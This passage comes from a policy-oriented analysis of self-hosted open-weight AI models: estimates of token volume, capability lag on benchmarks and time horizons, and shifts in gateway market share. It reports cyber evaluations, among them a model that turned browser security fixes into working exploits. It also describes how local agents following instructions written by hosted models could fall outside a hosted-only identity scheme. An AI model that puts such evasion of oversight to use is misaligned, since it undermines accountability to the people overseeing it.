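| **All tokens a day** | **360 million** | **36 billion** | **4.9 trillion** |

The high estimate is nearly 14,000 times the low one. The number of servers accounts for a factor of 5 and hours of work for a factor of 42, so knowing how busy the servers are would narrow the range much more than a better scan would. An uptime of 87% means a server was on for 21 hours a day, but it may have been idle for most of that time.

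Most Ollama servers aren't exposed, so the total for exposed servers has to be scaled up. If between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 are exposed, the middle case gives 0.36 to 3.6 trillion tokens a day across all servers, or about 0.2 to 1.7 trillion counting only the 48% of hosts that advertise tool calling. The high case can't be right for every server, because with 1 in 100 exposed it would give 490 trillion tokens a day, more than the 440 trillion Exponential View estimated for all providers in the world.

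Company servers probably account for more self-hosted use than home computers do. Suppose a company server with several data-centre GPUs produces 2,000 output tokens a second by answering many requests at once. If it runs 12 hours a day with 25 input tokens for each output token, it processes about 2.2 billion tokens a day, roughly as many as 950 of the exposed servers process in the middle case. Eight such servers could handle all of AT&T's open-model work, and internet scans would not find them.

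AT&T's own figures allow another rough check. If each of the 500 largest American companies processed 18 billion tokens a day on open models, the self-hosted total would be 9 trillion a day if they self-hosted all of it and 0.9 trillion if they self-hosted a tenth. AT&T is probably a heavier user than most of the 500, which makes 9 trillion look high, but the calculation leaves out smaller companies and every company outside the United States. One very large technology company could also change the result. Meta's employees used about 2 trillion tokens a day in one month. If a company of that size moved the same work to open models in its own data centres, it would add as much to the total as 111 companies like AT&T.

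Adding the two parts gives roughly 1 to 10 trillion self-hosted tokens a day outside mainland China. The scans include Chinese hosts, but removing 30% of them would matter little compared with the other uncertainties. Counting all these tokens as agentic overestimates self-hosted agent use. If hosted agents use 81 to 269 trillion tokens a day, self-hosted agents would account for 0.4% to 11% of the total. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the true figure could lie outside the range.

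### What data would narrow the range

The most useful addition would be a survey of who operates the software that serves companies' models and how many tokens that software processes each day. Even 200 answers from large companies, weighted by size, would replace the assumption that 500 companies resemble AT&T. Companies that already publish their open-model share could also state where those models run.

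Cloud companies know how many GPUs each customer rents and whether the machines run steadily, as they tend to when serving a model, or in the long bursts typical of training. Customers can't easily supply this evidence themselves. If cloud companies reported the total number of rented GPUs that appear to serve models, the figure would cover self-hosting on rented machines without revealing any prompts.

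The estimate for personal computers lacks the hours of work and the share of servers that are exposed. A few hundred volunteers could supply both by running a small program that records how many tokens their Ollama server processes and whether it accepts outside connections. Volunteers would probably be heavier users than average, so the result would be an upper estimate, but it would still narrow the 42-fold range in the table.

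Hugging Face could quickly improve the download figures, because it already offers model publishers on one of its paid plans a count of unique downloaders and anonymised logs of individual requests. If Alibaba or DeepSeek published the number of separate organisations that download each large model, excluding known test systems and inference hosts, we could reasonably estimate the number of potential self-hosters. We still wouldn't know how many tokens they process.

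## Judging which self-hosted models can carry long tasks

Self-hosters may process 1 to 10 trillion tokens each day. Those tokens could come from chatbots on home computers or from agents that can work their way through a company's network for hours. The agents are a much bigger concern for an identity scheme. A claim such as "open models are four months behind" is a limited guide to what self-hosters can do, because it describes only the best open model on some benchmark. It doesn't show how long a task that model can finish, and most people who could download the model couldn't run it.

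### Measuring a capability lag

A capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed-weight one on a given measure. The simplest way to measure it is to pick a score and count the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI released its closed o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of a little over four months.

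This method shows the age of the closed models that open models have now matched, but not how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. A forward-looking average of catch-up times would be too short for recent closed models, because only the quick catch-ups have happened so far.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. The average was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

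A four-month lag seems short for an 8-point gap, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Individual models can also lag by more than four months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch's way of averaging may explain the difference, but four months is probably nearer the short end of the range the index supports than the middle.

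Cybersecurity tests mostly give longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch put the lag on its cyber index at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This analysis is particularly useful here because it reports short and long tasks separately.

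For the short tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems. The problems ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years of experience in security. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The main long task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for cyber tasks. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled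 because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. According to the technology news site The Decoder, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

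### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on close copies of them, but can't easily do so when the questions are secret. An informal comparison from spring 2026 applied the date-matching method to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, the usual figures understate the lag by almost half.

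The private figure may be too high. People who run private benchmarks often test open models through outside hosts that promise not to keep the data, and those hosts sometimes serve a model with small faults that lower its scores. OpenAI has had access to part of one nominally private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. Private benchmarks also test fewer open models, so an untested model may have been capable of a given score months before the first tested one reached it.

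Degraded service makes a comparison of models less reliable, but it is less of a problem when estimating the performance self-hosters get, because an operator who compresses a model and sets up the serving software alone can make the same mistakes as a careless host, or worse ones.

In the newsletter post *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026), who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argues that any single number for the gap hides where open models are weak. He thinks leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, though he considers their models strong. Open models are very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks and surprisingly good on many others. He finds them less robust with long contexts, so users have to restart an agent with a fresh context more often than with Claude or Codex. That weakness would matter much more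 in an unattended task that runs for hours than in a chat.

The blogger thezvi reached a similar view in *On Kimi K3* when the model came out in July 2026. He put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

### The case that open models do real work

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by open models. They argue that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks typical of each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

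In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are few for a trend, though, and the halving depends on which pair of models one chooses, since 6 months is 70% of 8.5. They also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

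Independent tests of agent work give their case some support. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) had 26 models read reports of computer intrusions, search a live store of system logs for evidence, and write a rule to detect each attack. With a generous limit on the number of messages, the open GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 and cost $2 for 50 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. The paper claims parity among the leading models but no exact ranking, since a second run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70.

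At the benchmark's standard limit of 70 messages, an agent that ran out scored zero even for the stages it had completed. DeepSeek's V4 Flash hit the limit in 12 of 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it was allowed more messages. A tight limit can therefore make a competent model that needs many messages look incapable, and an operator who runs the model at home has little reason to impose one.

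However, these tasks are fairly short, and most models finished most of them within 70 messages. The work also follows a fixed sequence of stages. The seven closed models didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the leading closed models in September.

Epoch's list includes a more worrying example. In October 2026 its researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The model can therefore do consequential work, however far it lags on average.

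### From a lag to a time horizon

The most direct measure of whether a model can carry a long task is its time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the main source of these figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and updates it from time to time. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then has each model attempt every task six times. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

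A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, and agents usually finish them faster. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because they need no background knowledge of the project and a program can check the answer. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

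METR has measured few open-weight models. Its update log lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and, in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. All the models it added between then and May 2026 were closed. Testing an open model takes extra work because METR first has to find a host that serves the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks.

Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 80% figure may be more relevant for unattended work, since an agent that fails half its tasks needs someone to check them.

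*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Time horizons on checkable software tasks therefore probably overstate how well any model, open or closed, handles long work in general.

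For open models that METR hasn't measured, a lag can be converted into a rough horizon. Suppose that the horizon of the best closed models doubles every D months, and that the best open model today equals the best closed model of L months ago. The closed frontier has doubled L/D times since then, so:

open horizon ÷ closed horizon = 2^(−L/D)

METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months, compared with the roughly seven months it had first estimated for 2019 to 2024. With D at 4, a lag of 4 months gives a half and a lag of 7 months gives about 0.3. The result is sensitive to both numbers:

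| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 7 months | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 10 months | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

If the best closed model had a time horizon of 16 hours, the upper limit of METR's reliable range in May 2026, the best open model would have a horizon of about 8 hours with a 4-month lag, 5 hours with a 7-month lag and 3 hours with a 10-month lag.

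The formula assumes that the closed frontier grew smoothly, and that open models trail by as much on long tasks as on the benchmarks used to estimate the lag. Kimi K2 Thinking is a useful check on both assumptions. Its horizon was close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 8.4 months earlier. For that lag, the formula gives a ratio of 0.23, but K2 Thinking's horizon was about 0.4 of GPT-5's. Closed horizons grow in jumps, and GPT-5's was still the longest METR had measured when K2 Thinking came out.

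The other assumption was wrong in the opposite direction. K2 Thinking scores 145.6 on Epoch AI's index and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, so someone who estimated K2 Thinking's horizon from the index would have expected it to beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet comfortably, and it didn't. One model can't establish a pattern, but this result fits Lambert's observation about long records.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag between open and closed models directly from METR's data. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate as 4.4 months, with the time horizons of open models doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5. If those rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, and if Mozilla used only METR's published results, its data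 included no open model newer than K2 Thinking. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

#### Whether repeated attempts close the gap

Open models are cheap, so an operator could run one several times and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs. A forum user called louismegatron applied this to METR's older data and concluded that two runs of a Chinese model would usually match the best American one.

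After other users objected, louismegatron looked at the results for individual tasks and withdrew the claim. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi almost always failed, however many times it tried, while the American models could still succeed. Repeated attempts help only when the model sometimes completes the task and the operator can tell which attempt worked. Checking this may be easy for code with good tests but is much harder for a negotiation or a piece of research. Trying again also can't undo some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account.

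### What happens without instructions

An agent working unsupervised has to decide the steps for itself. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 brain-scan analysis tasks. Each model did every task twice, once with a protocol that specified the tools, steps and settings, and once with only the goal, the data and the required outputs. The score was usually the share of patients' scans for which the output passed every check.

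All 19 models scored lower without the protocol, but the 11 closed models lost an average of 0.09 and the eight open ones lost 0.38. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 0.99 to 0.95. The best open score fell from 0.85 to 0.66. Scores fell most on tasks with several steps, where the three best open models lost an average of 0.61, compared with 0.14 on single operations.

The multi-step result is the most relevant to long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability q and can't recover from errors, it completes n steps with probability q^n. At 99% per step, it would finish a 32-step task 72% of the time, but at 95% only 19% of the time. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a model that looks nearly as good on short tasks can still fail most long ones.

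NIBench can't be used as a general comparison of open and closed models, because the open models it tested were small. The largest had 122 billion parameters, and six of the eight had between 27 and 35 billion. Their names are in Ollama's format, which suggests that Zhong and colleagues ran compressed copies. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 might have done much better. Each model ran only once per condition, and the agent program was built on Anthropic's software, which may have suited Claude, though OpenAI's models also did well with it.

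The test is more informative about self-hosting because it includes small models of the kind a laboratory or small company can run, and Zhong and colleagues ran them locally. The results suggest that these models can follow a procedure someone else has written but often can't devise one.

The missing procedure could come from a stronger model. Zhong and colleagues had agents turn their experience on some tasks into written skill files and gave the files to other models. With a file from Claude, the open GLM-4.7-flash scored 0.45 on new tasks, compared with 0.36 with its own file. An operator could therefore pay for a hosted model once to write the instructions and have a local model follow them repeatedly. A scheme limited to hosted services would at most identify the agent that wrote the instructions.

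The longest coding tests also show that a small gap on hard tasks can become a large one on harder tasks. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports figures from the model's developer, now called Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was one percentage point behind Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, whose projects take from hours to dozens of hours. On SWE-Marathon, which includes tasks such as building a compiler, it got half Opus 4.8's score. A month later, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot claimed first place on SWE-Marathon for K3. If independent tests confirm this, the gap on very long tasks may be closing quickly, though only for a model that few people can run.

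### Open models that few people can run

The first limit on self-hosting is memory, because the machine has to hold the model's weights. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers and users often compress weights to 4 bits per parameter. At that size, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs about 1.4 terabytes and a 27-billion-parameter model about 14 gigabytes.

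Actual files are somewhat larger than the formula's estimate, usually because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Artificial Analysis (2025) lists the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, at about 594 gigabytes, so the formula's estimate of 500 gigabytes is 16% too low. Kimi K3's files take about 1,560 gigabytes, compared with an estimate of 1,400.

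Many large models are made up of sub-networks called "experts" and use only a few of them for any request. K3 uses 16 of its 896. This greatly reduces the computation needed but doesn't reduce the memory much, since the next request may need different experts.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | A machine that could plausibly run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | One very large server, or several linked ones for heavy use |
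| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight large data-centre GPUs |
| Qwen 3.5, large version | 397 billion | 199 GB | A server with two to four data-centre GPUs |
| Qwen 3.5, medium version | 122 billion | 61 GB | One data-centre GPU or a powerful workstation |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | A gaming PC with a 24 GB graphics card |

The machines in the last column are estimates. Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the record of the task so far, because the serving software stores some numbers for every token in it. If a model has 60 layers and stores 2,000 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, a record of 100,000 tokens takes 12 gigabytes. With the 14 gigabytes of weights, the total would no longer fit on a 24-gigabyte card. An operator could compress the record, shorten it or move part of the model to slower memory, but each of these tends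 to reduce quality or speed, so small machines perform worst on long tasks.

Kimi K3 is an open model, but it is expensive to self-host. According to Tom's Hardware, vLLM's developers recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for it, with several servers for production traffic, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more accelerators. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, 64 accelerators would cost about $4,600 a day, or $1.7 million a year. A large bank, a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, but only heavy use would make self-hosting cheaper than buying tokens from a host.

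Mozilla's report also distinguishes the best open model overall from the best one that fits a given machine. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader. The best model for a single server scored 52.6, about 10 points behind the leader, and the best for a single GPU scored 40, about 23 points behind. The four-month lag is for a different class of model than those that fit on a single GPU.

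In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Its index scores are consistent with this. Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, from February 2026, scores 144.9, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, that lag leaves the Qwen model with less than a fifth of the closed frontier's horizon.

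The formula would give the Qwen model a horizon of two or three hours with a 16-hour frontier, which may be too high. The model scores slightly lower than Kimi K2 Thinking, whose measured horizon was under an hour. If index scores are any guide to the horizons of open models, an hour is a better estimate.

Newer small models do better than older ones, at least on structured tasks. In the intrusion-detection test by Garg and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.68, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Slightly older models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, scored 0.52 and 0.49. Larger models don't always do better. Inkling-Small, which needs a 180-gigabyte data-centre GPU, scored only 0.50. A good 27-billion-parameter model can already do a skilled analyst's routine work when the stages are fixed, but there is no comparable evidence that one can work alone for a day.

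### A procedure for a capability cut-off

These results can be turned into a filter for self-hosted activity as follows.

1. **Fix a task length and a success rate.** Four hours at 50% is a reasonable choice, and a stricter version would use 80%. The line should stay where it is as closed models improve. A relative line, such as half the best closed horizon, would exclude models that had lost none of their ability to do harm.
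2. **Group open models by the machine they need.** One consumer GPU, one server and several servers are enough. For each group, take the best model that fits, compressed as an operator would compress it.
3. **Use a measured horizon if there is one.** Otherwise, apply the formula with a range of lags. For the largest models, 4 to 10 months covers both the public and the private benchmarks. For models on one consumer GPU, 10 to 12 months is more realistic.
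4. **Test the model on multi-step tasks without a protocol.** If it loses most of its score, as the best open models in NIBench did on such tasks, count it as capable only for operators who have written procedures.
5. **Sort each group into above, below or uncertain.** Include the uncertain groups in a high estimate of capable activity and leave them out of a low one.
6. **Repeat the exercise every few months**, or whenever a much better small model comes out.

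In May 2026, when the closed frontier was at 16 hours, the formula puts the largest open models at 3 to 8 hours, so they were probably above a four-hour line. It puts models that run on one consumer GPU at 2 to 3 hours, and the comparison with K2 Thinking suggests about one hour, so they were below the line. Models that run on a single server fall somewhere between and count as uncertain.

By November 2026, the same sorting would be less clear. If these horizons kept doubling every four months, another six months would multiply them by nearly three, which could take the best models for one consumer GPU past four hours. Those models would then also belong in the uncertain group until someone measures them directly. The models of 8 to 14 billion parameters that are most common on exposed Ollama servers are much weaker and can reasonably stay below the threshold for now.

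## Measuring how fast the share is shifting

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 13% in April 2026 to 56% in August, a 4.3-fold increase. A share can't keep growing at a constant rate because it can't exceed 100%, so comparing how fast the share is shifting on different gateways, or extending a trend, requires a different measure.

### From shares to odds

The odds of a share s are s ÷ (1 − s). For open-weight models, this is the number of tokens they process per token processed by closed models. The odds were 0.13 ÷ 0.87 = 0.149 in April and 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27 in August, so they rose about 8.5-fold in four months, or 1.71-fold a month. Another 8.5-fold rise would take the share to 92%.

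If open-weight tokens multiply by a each month and closed-weight tokens by b, the odds (open-weight tokens divided by closed-weight tokens) multiply by a ÷ b, whatever the starting share. The same monthly factor moves the share slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle. Multiplying the odds by 1.71 adds 7 percentage points to a share of 13%, 13 points to a share of 50% and only 2 points to a share of 95%.

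| Series | Start | End | Rise in odds | Factor per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, tokens, December 2025 to April 2026 | 7% | 13% | 2.0-fold | 1.19 |
| Vercel, tokens, April to August 2026 | 13% | 56% | 8.5-fold | 1.71 |
| Vercel, tokens, July to September 2026 | 36% | 71% | 4.4-fold | 2.09 |
| Vercel, spending, July to September 2026 | 8.6% | 23% | 3.2-fold | 1.78 |
| OpenRouter, tokens, mid-April to summer 2026 | 48.4% | 72.9% | 2.9-fold | 1.30 |
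| OpenRouter, spending, mid-April to summer 2026 | 15.3% | 25.6% | 1.9-fold | 1.18 |

The OpenRouter rows use the June to October sample as a reading for mid-August. They also combine two sources, but Taboga's weekly estimates, which use one method throughout, give a similar factor of 1.33 a month from January to July. The odds doubled in about five and a half weeks on Vercel and about eleven weeks on OpenRouter. The shift was faster on Vercel partly because open models started from a much lower share there and were catching up. By September the two gateways had similar shares.

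The first row uses Banyan Hill's 7% for December instead of the 10% mentioned earlier. Adjusting July's token share for Vercel's later method puts it between 38% and 43%. On that basis, the token odds rose 3.2-fold to 4-fold from July to September, and spending may have shifted just as fast.

The ratio of open-weight to closed spending equals the ratio of open-weight to closed tokens multiplied by the price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one. On OpenRouter, that relative price fell from about a fifth in April to an eighth over the summer, so spending shifted toward open-weight models more slowly than tokens did. On Vercel, the relative price rose in July because customers began using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which Vercel says cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

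Single days are poor endpoints for measuring the shift. Constellation Research compares a share of 28.4% on 24 June with a record 62% on 22 August, a 4.1-fold rise in the odds. But 24 June was a Wednesday and 22 August a Saturday, when offices are closed and consumer applications probably make up more of the traffic. The monthly shares for June and August give a 3.1-fold rise in the odds.

A study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation found that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens in the European Union rose from about 15% to 58% in a year, according to Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland und Europa*. That is a 7.8-fold rise in the odds, nearly as large as Vercel's but over a period three times as long. The share measures where models come from, not whether they are open.

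### A falling share and falling use

Closed models can lose share while their use grows. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 0.34 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week of January 2025 and 13.19 trillion in a week of July 2026. Their use rose nearly forty-fold, but total OpenRouter traffic grew about 109-fold, so their share fell from 64% to 23%.

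When closed models lose share, their use still grows if total traffic grows by a factor larger than their old share divided by their new one. In July, closed models' share on Vercel fell from 71% to 64%, so total traffic had to grow by about 11% to keep their use steady. It grew by 59%, so closed-model tokens rose by about 43% and open-weight tokens nearly doubled.

In September, however, closed-model use on Vercel may have fallen. The closed share of tokens fell from 44% to 29%, so total traffic would have had to grow by 52% in one month to keep closed use level. OpenRouter's traffic grew by about 41% that month. If Vercel's grew at the same rate, its customers used about 7% fewer closed-model tokens than in August.

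Over a longer period, spending on the frontier labs' closed models through Vercel has increased tenfold while their share fell, according to Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026), which doesn't give the starting date. Growth in the use of both kinds of model doesn't establish the article's suggestion that they may be complements, because closed use might have grown even faster without a cheap alternative.

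### Removing the largest models

DeepSeek accounts for all of the growth in Vercel's open-weight share between April and June. The headline share was 11% in April, 29% in June and 36% in July. With DeepSeek's tokens removed from both the open count and the total, the share was at least 10% in April, about 8% in June and about 15% in July. The other open-weight developers together therefore lost share in the spring and regained it in July, when their odds roughly doubled from the month before while the headline odds rose by a factor of 1.4.

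OpenRouter easily passes the same test. DeepSeek's V4 Flash led the gateway with 5.3 trillion tokens a week, according to Begeek's *Anthropic garde la main sur l’argent de l’IA*. If that figure applies to the week of 20 July, removing V4 Flash lowers the share outside the four US developers' closed models only from 77% to 75%. Use was also spread over several developers. The top five models in OpenRouter's June ranking were open-weight models from five companies, with 11 to 18.4 trillion tokens each, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), which cites a report by Mozilla. Claude Opus 4.7 came sixth with 9 trillion.

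Removing only open models always makes the open share look smaller. A fairer test is to remove the largest model of each kind, recalculate the odds for every month, and see whether the speed of the shift changes.

Individual customers are harder to remove from the data because the gateways don't publish token counts by customer, but a single one can change the share a lot. If one company had accounted for a tenth of Vercel's tokens in April and moved all of them from closed to open models, the open share would have risen from 13% to 23%, doubling the odds.

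Vercel publishes a rough substitute for this test. In July the average price per token on the gateway fell by 13.6%, but the median team that used more than 10 million tokens in both months paid 2.9% less per token. In August, Kitson reports, the average fell by 23.2% and the median by 7.6%. The typical established customer's price fell much less than the overall average, which suggests that very large customers or new ones account for most of the shift.

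### Forces that favour open models

Price per token exaggerates how much customers save by using open models. The more relevant measure is the cost of a finished task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Taboga compares the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a large set of tests. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,753 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3's list prices are 40% to 50% below Sol's, but it cost only 29% less to test because it produced about 130 million output tokens, while the median model produced 63 million. Such wordiness also inflates open models' share of tokens without any more work getting done.

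At those costs, K3 is cheaper per finished task than Opus 4.8 if it succeeds at least 65% as often. The cheapest model in Taboga's comparison was xAI's closed Grok 4.5 at $640, slightly less than the open GLM-5.2 at $712. Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. Much of the price advantage therefore comes from a few very cheap models.

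Price differences matter more for agents because they call a model many times per task. The 1.15 million input tokens in the twenty-step task described earlier would cost $5.75 on Opus 4.8 and $1.61 on GLM-5.2, at list prices without caching. A company that runs thousands of such tasks a day has a good reason to test the cheaper model.

The share can shift without whole tasks moving, because an agent program can send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. High-volume workloads already use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Tunguz (2026) estimates in *Model Release Exhaustion* that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens run on models below the state of the art. Jesse Zhang, head of the software company Decagon, describes a cycle in which companies try new uses on the best closed models and move them to open ones once they work.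 If he is right, the open share depends partly on how fast new uses appear.

Control over data also favours open models, though its effect is hard to measure. Mozilla reports that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted services, apparently those of Chinese developers. Companies there have responded by banning these services and running the downloaded weights themselves.

### Forces that favour closed models

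Closed-model developers can cut prices too. In July, 85% of the volume OpenAI added on Vercel went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper versions of their flagship models in September, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). The open share still rose that month, but a price cut late in September would barely affect the month's total.

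Anthropic's lead in spending has since shrunk quickly. Its share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 64% in August to about 32% in the November report, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenAI didn't gain the share Anthropic lost, as its own share was nearly 15%, about the same as in June. Some of Anthropic's decline may reflect its customers choosing its cheaper models, and some may reflect a change in how Vercel counts.

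The best open models are getting more expensive. DeepSeek R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens in January 2025, while Kimi K3 launched at $3 and $15. The evidence that developers are withholding weights is weaker. Moonshot launched K3 before releasing its weights, but Chinese policy, including the government's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, still favours open release. If the Chinese government restricted exports, it would reverse this openness much faster than rising prices could.

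Hardware limits also slow open models. K3 was the slowest model in Taboga's comparison, at 33 output tokens a second against 58 for Opus 4.8. Moonshot soon ran out of serving capacity, and few operators could run K3 themselves.

Large companies also have trouble putting open models into use. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers adding AI features used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But 51% of teams using open models had reached production, compared with 63% of teams using closed ones. The gap was wider among large companies, at 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones. Mozilla blames operating tools and trust rather than a lack of resources, which would have mattered less at larger companies.

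### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Limits on access to the strongest closed models could push customers towards open ones, and an unplanned test of this came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a US export-control directive barred it from supplying the model to foreign nationals. According to @IT, Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

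In dollars, the shift seems to have been from one closed developer to another. In Vercel's figures, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. OpenAI's share of tokens fell over the same month, so it was getting more expensive work, as one would expect if users of a premium model had switched to it. Open models stayed under 4% of spending.

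Spending figures could hide a move to open models, however, because GLM-5.2's list prices are between a seventh and an eleventh of Fable 5's. If all the usage behind Anthropic's four-point loss in spending share had moved to GLM-5.2 with the same number of tokens, the open share would have risen by only about half a point. GLM-5.2 became available through its developer's API on 16 June, four days after the suspension, and its daily volume grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. The totals don't show how much of that growth came from Fable 5 users who had lost access and how much from ordinary interest in a new model.

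When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel concludes that the returning work came from different customers, which may be too strong. The model had been available for only four days in June, so most of July's users would have been new even if every early user had come back.

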